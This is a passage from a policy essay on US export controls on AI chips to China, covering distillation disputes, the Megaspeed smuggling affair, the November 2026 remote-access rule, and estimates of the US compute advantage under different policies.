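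But the gap between Chinese and American models is small. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, put V4 about eight months behind the best American systems. Less than three months later, the benchmarking firm Arena.ai ranked Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first in six of seven key categories, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*. American and British government testers put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Arena.ai ranks models by which answers users prefer, so the government tests are a better guide to ability.

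A lag of six to eight months is surprisingly short if compute is the central bottleneck. Leaks in the controls partly explain it. In a statement quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, the White House said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, a Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. K3 is therefore poor evidence that China can manage without American chips. Demand for K3 made the shortage of compute clearer. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

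### Open-weight models and distillation

Pottinger also attributes the small gap to theft. In *How China Is Stealing America's AI*, published in The Free Press in September 2026, he and Tobin wrote that American companies would spend about $700 billion that year on data centers, chips and computing power. They argued that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were undermining that investment by copying American work. Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash already use such models.

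The copying works by distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks an American model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than the original research. Pottinger and Tobin accept distillation when the owner gives permission. Apple, for example, pays Google for permission to distill Gemini for Siri.

They pointed out that K3 has identified itself as Claude, and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on huge amounts of Claude's output. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model trained on web pages can learn to use the name. Statements from Anthropic and the White House are better evidence. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of using millions of exchanges with American models, according to Axios' *China just erased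 America's AI lead* (2026). The White House said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that technology companies rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material in an open letter that OpenAI later signed. The companies wanted lawmakers to distinguish distillation from unlawful copying and to address unlawful copying through specific legal and commercial rules. Huang would treat unauthorized distillation as a breach of a company's terms of use and leave it to the courts, Sobolik reported in *America's NIMBY Problem*. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic loses customers to cheap Chinese models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

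Distillation probably explains some but not all of China's progress. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that copying alone can't explain how close K3 is to the best American models, and that Chinese talent and investment deserve much of the credit.

Chip controls do little to stop distillation, because the copier needs only access to an American model, and the American company's own chips produce the answers. Distillation also makes the controls less effective, because copying takes less compute than original research. The controls can still limit how large a model the copier trains on those answers and how many customers it serves. Controls on sales to China can't affect people elsewhere who download a Chinese model and run it on their own chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that tighter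 access to chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027.

### What he wants from Congress and allies

In January 2026, Pottinger asked Congress to close the loopholes, reverse the H200 decision, put lasting limits into law and stop illicit use of American AI technology. A year earlier, he and Amodei had proposed that data centers in countries China might use to get around the controls receive American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. Pottinger was not worried that a ban would push Beijing to spend more on its own chips. He said the United States should let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place if it wanted to.

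Pottinger wanted allies to "level up" to American rules. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China lithography machines, and service equipment in Chinese factories, in ways that American companies cannot. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers imported older machines from the Netherlands in 2023 and 2024, and those machines need constant attention from ASML's engineers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, told an FDD Action briefing that ending sales and servicing was the only way to hold back Huawei's chip production in the near future.

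Washington has since adopted part of this program. The rule of November 16, 2026 requires licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and bars China from renting large quantities of chips that it may not buy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire expected Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools that China can still get. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. As McGuire describes it, that ban would not cover the H200, so the decision Pottinger most wanted Congress to reverse would stand.

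## The case for selling chips and the evidence on each dispute

Supporters of chip sales think that China will build powerful AI with or without American chips, and that the United States is better off if China uses American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in May 2025, "The question is not whether China will have AI, it already does," according to Value the Markets' *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war*. That October he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," he said in an interview covered by Ma (2025) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*.

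Trump's officials argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that summer that a ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. In theory, sales would weaken Huawei by taking revenue it could spend on research. They would also keep developers writing code for Nvidia's software, so fewer of them would use Huawei's and help it find and fix faults.

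Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the H200 rule on different grounds in January 2026. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressed Nvidia's best chips would stay off limits, The Star reported. He also pointed to the cap on sales and said Chinese companies could not use the chips to build data centers abroad. When a congressman raised nuclear weapons design, Kratsios replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these."

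Kratsios's defense is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's, because it depends on Nvidia selling few chips, and Nvidia can take much business from Huawei only by selling many. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that the White House had considered options ranging from exporting nothing to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. Trump settled on the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. That conclusion was reasonable, but it ignored how few chips Huawei could make.

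Critics who don't sell chips have made related arguments. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, because a shortage will make China invest more in its own. It adds that Huawei's phones and other devices are common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so customers there might buy everything from Huawei if its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail, partly because AI has outgrown a policy centered on hardware. That goes too far, because many Chinese developers still name compute as their main constraint.

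In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins (2025) took a middle position. He called the H200 decision "strategically baffling" but thought the number of chips sold mattered far more than which model was sold. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year if nothing limited sales. That would cut the American advantage in installed compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. Selling a couple of hundred thousand chips would reduce it much less, and many of those would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. Phillips-Robins expected Washington to release the chips slowly. BIS instead approved more than 879,000 AI chips, and deliveries were small only because Beijing held them back.

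People on both sides have something to gain. Nvidia estimated that the April 2025 restrictions would cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and also wants limits on how fast the leading developers advance. Rhodium Group points out that the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too. Pottinger and Buchanan both do advisory work. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against production and trade figures, and to give less weight to either side's forecasts.

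### Does selling chips slow China's own industry?

Pottinger's main reply to the dependence argument is that Beijing will fund a chip industry whatever Washington lets companies sell. He has also pointed to Nortel and Lucent, two North American makers of telephone equipment that sold to China and later lost ground to Huawei. The example shows that foreign sales don't necessarily stop a Chinese rival from growing, but those sales may not have caused the two companies' decline, since the dot-com collapse also hurt both badly.

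Beijing's conduct is better evidence for Pottinger. Its self-reliance policy long predates the AI chip controls, as Phillips-Robins notes. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Chinese customs officials first kept the chips out, and Beijing later admitted only a small share of them. Chinese developers can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let them import. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

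The shortage of chips in China also weakens the dependence argument. Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand, so a Chinese company that buys an H200 is probably adding to the Huawei chips it can get, and Huawei can sell any chip that company turns down to another buyer. Nvidia would have to satisfy the unmet demand before it could take customers from Huawei. The chips that BIS approved had about as much processing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026, and even they might not have been enough. Sales large enough to hurt Huawei would therefore first give Chinese developers much more compute.

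Critics are right, though, that the controls helped Huawei get started. Chinese internet companies that preferred Nvidia had to try Huawei's chips, and their orders and complaints helped Huawei improve. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts as saying that American pressure is speeding up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and has reason to present the controls as futile, but the claim is plausible. Lifting the controls now would not undo the effect, because Beijing is itself reserving much of the home market for Chinese chipmakers.

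So for the next year or two, sales would probably add to China's compute without doing much to slow Huawei. That could change once Chinese factories catch up with demand. If both governments then allowed large sales and Huawei had to cut prices or was left with unsold chips, the dependence argument would look much stronger. Phillips-Robins adds that taking Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which would keep Chinese factories from catching up.

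### The Megaspeed affair

In their January 2025 essay, Amodei and Pottinger warned that Chinese shell companies were getting around the controls through data centers abroad. The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore.

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip restrictions to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, drawing on New York Times reporting, that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to becoming its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

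Estimates of how much Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought vary. Bloomberg's analysis of customs records found that at least $4.6 billion of it, or roughly 136,000 chips, reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary (Dubitsky, *Nvidia*, 2026). Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters report covered by International Business Times (*Reuters*, 2026). Contracts can include equipment that never arrived, so the customs figure is a safer estimate of deliveries, although it may miss some.

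Huang has testified that Nvidia cut off Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company resisted inspections of its equipment (*Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, The News International, 2026). Other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation but halted it after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a New York Times story summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Trump had approved action against chip sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled.

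The matter became a scandal in November 2026, when the press reported that Huang had an undisclosed personal connection to a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, though Sacks and Elon Musk have publicly doubted this. Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, which then took direct charge of export compliance. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day, less than two weeks after he left, and cited input from the US government.

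House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him telling the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion. He maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had followed the rules, but did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

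The public record establishes that Megaspeed obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, that Nvidia had doubts about it by mid-2025, and that smugglers have taken Nvidia systems into China. Three more serious claims are still allegations: that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, that it sent chips to China, and that Nvidia knew. The first matters legally because, until November 2026, a truly Singaporean company could rent chips in Malaysia to Alibaba without breaking the rules, but a company really headquartered in China needed a license to buy them at all. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters, which could show what the department told Nvidia about Megaspeed.

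### Can Washington enforce the controls?

Skeptics see such cases as proof that chip controls can't work, and the leaks do go well beyond Megaspeed. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares trade statistics for servers. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment first goes and China records where the goods were made, so the gap suggests that servers reached China through other countries. Many are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is what AI servers cost. The paper estimates the value visible in public trade data for 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

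Prosecutors have caught only a little of this smuggling. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, many of them H200s, according to The Wire China.

These failures are weaker evidence about what enforcement can achieve than they seem, because Washington was hardly trying. The Trump administration had stopped enforcing some of Biden's restrictions without a coherent replacement, according to The Edge Singapore. BIS had to issue a notice confirming that the 2023 restrictions on Chinese companies abroad still applied. Advanced AI chips are also easier to police than most contraband, since one company designs most of them and a large data center is hard to hide.

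The rule of November 16, 2026 is a much more serious attempt. BIS published it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. As set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it has three main parts:

- **Remote access.** Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center abroad that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.
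- **Risky destinations.** Chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil need a license, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files reports.
- **Chip factories.** Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is exempt from the controls.

The rule has BIS decide applications for remote access case by case rather than banning it outright, so a lenient administration could still approve a lot of renting. The rule's effect also depends heavily on what sellers know about their customers, and the Megaspeed affair has shown that a seller may find out little and may not want to know more.

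Even so, the rule had effects within weeks. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia asked its server manufacturers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, data center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans. Further tightening is likely. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on November 29 that Washington would tighten the controls if chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026), and Huang's testimony that week indicated that they had.

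Neither of the two main bills in Congress had become law by December 5, 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, because the administration already keeps Blackwell chips from China, but it would stop a president from trading that restriction away for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would do more, because it would ban sales of ASML's immersion lithography machines to all of China, while current rules block sales only to some Chinese companies. The machines would also be much harder to smuggle than chips, since they are enormous and need the maker's engineers to keep them running.

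Counting chips would do most to settle whether enforcement works. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to each data center. Repeating the count in a year would show whether the November rule had stopped the leaks or only moved them to other countries.

### What the controls cost

Nvidia's losses are real but smaller than its figures imply. It took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, mostly for H20s and parts it could not easily sell elsewhere. The $8 billion in lost sales it forecast for the following quarter is a weaker measure of the cost to the United States, because American customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply and it could use much of the same factory capacity to make chips for them.

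Retaliation is a bigger worry. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that go into magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports in October, and Washington suspended its new rule as part of a truce later that month. Phillips-Robins rightly observes that Trump got the truce without offering any AI chips, but Trump did give up an export control. Beijing therefore has good reason to think that threatening to restrict rare earths works. After the November 2026 rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion" and promised unspecified "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

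Friction with allies comes as much from Washington's reversals as from the controls. For years American officials asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up sales to China for shared security. Phillips-Robins warned that those governments would wonder why they should keep doing so while Nvidia sold H200s there. The November rule creates a different grievance, because American cloud companies can get chips for Malaysia or Brazil without a license and local companies can't. Some of those local companies may turn to Huawei, a risk raised in the Brookings article, but Huawei can't meet demand at home and has few chips to spare.

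Rhodium Group has estimated the compute advantage the United States would get for these costs. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington closes the smuggling and rental loopholes and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table gives its estimates of how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

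| Policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. But if the critics are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the fair comparison is between the strict policy with fast growth and the transactional policy with slow growth. Both give the United States a fivefold lead. On these estimates, faster Chinese growth could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it couldn't make them worse than selling. The backfire argument would be stronger over a longer period, since a Chinese industry growing quickly in 2030 would probably keep narrowing the gap.

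The estimates cover only compute, so they leave out lost sales and any damage from a rare earth embargo. They also assume that Washington sticks to one policy. Rhodium Group thinks it more likely that fear of retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.
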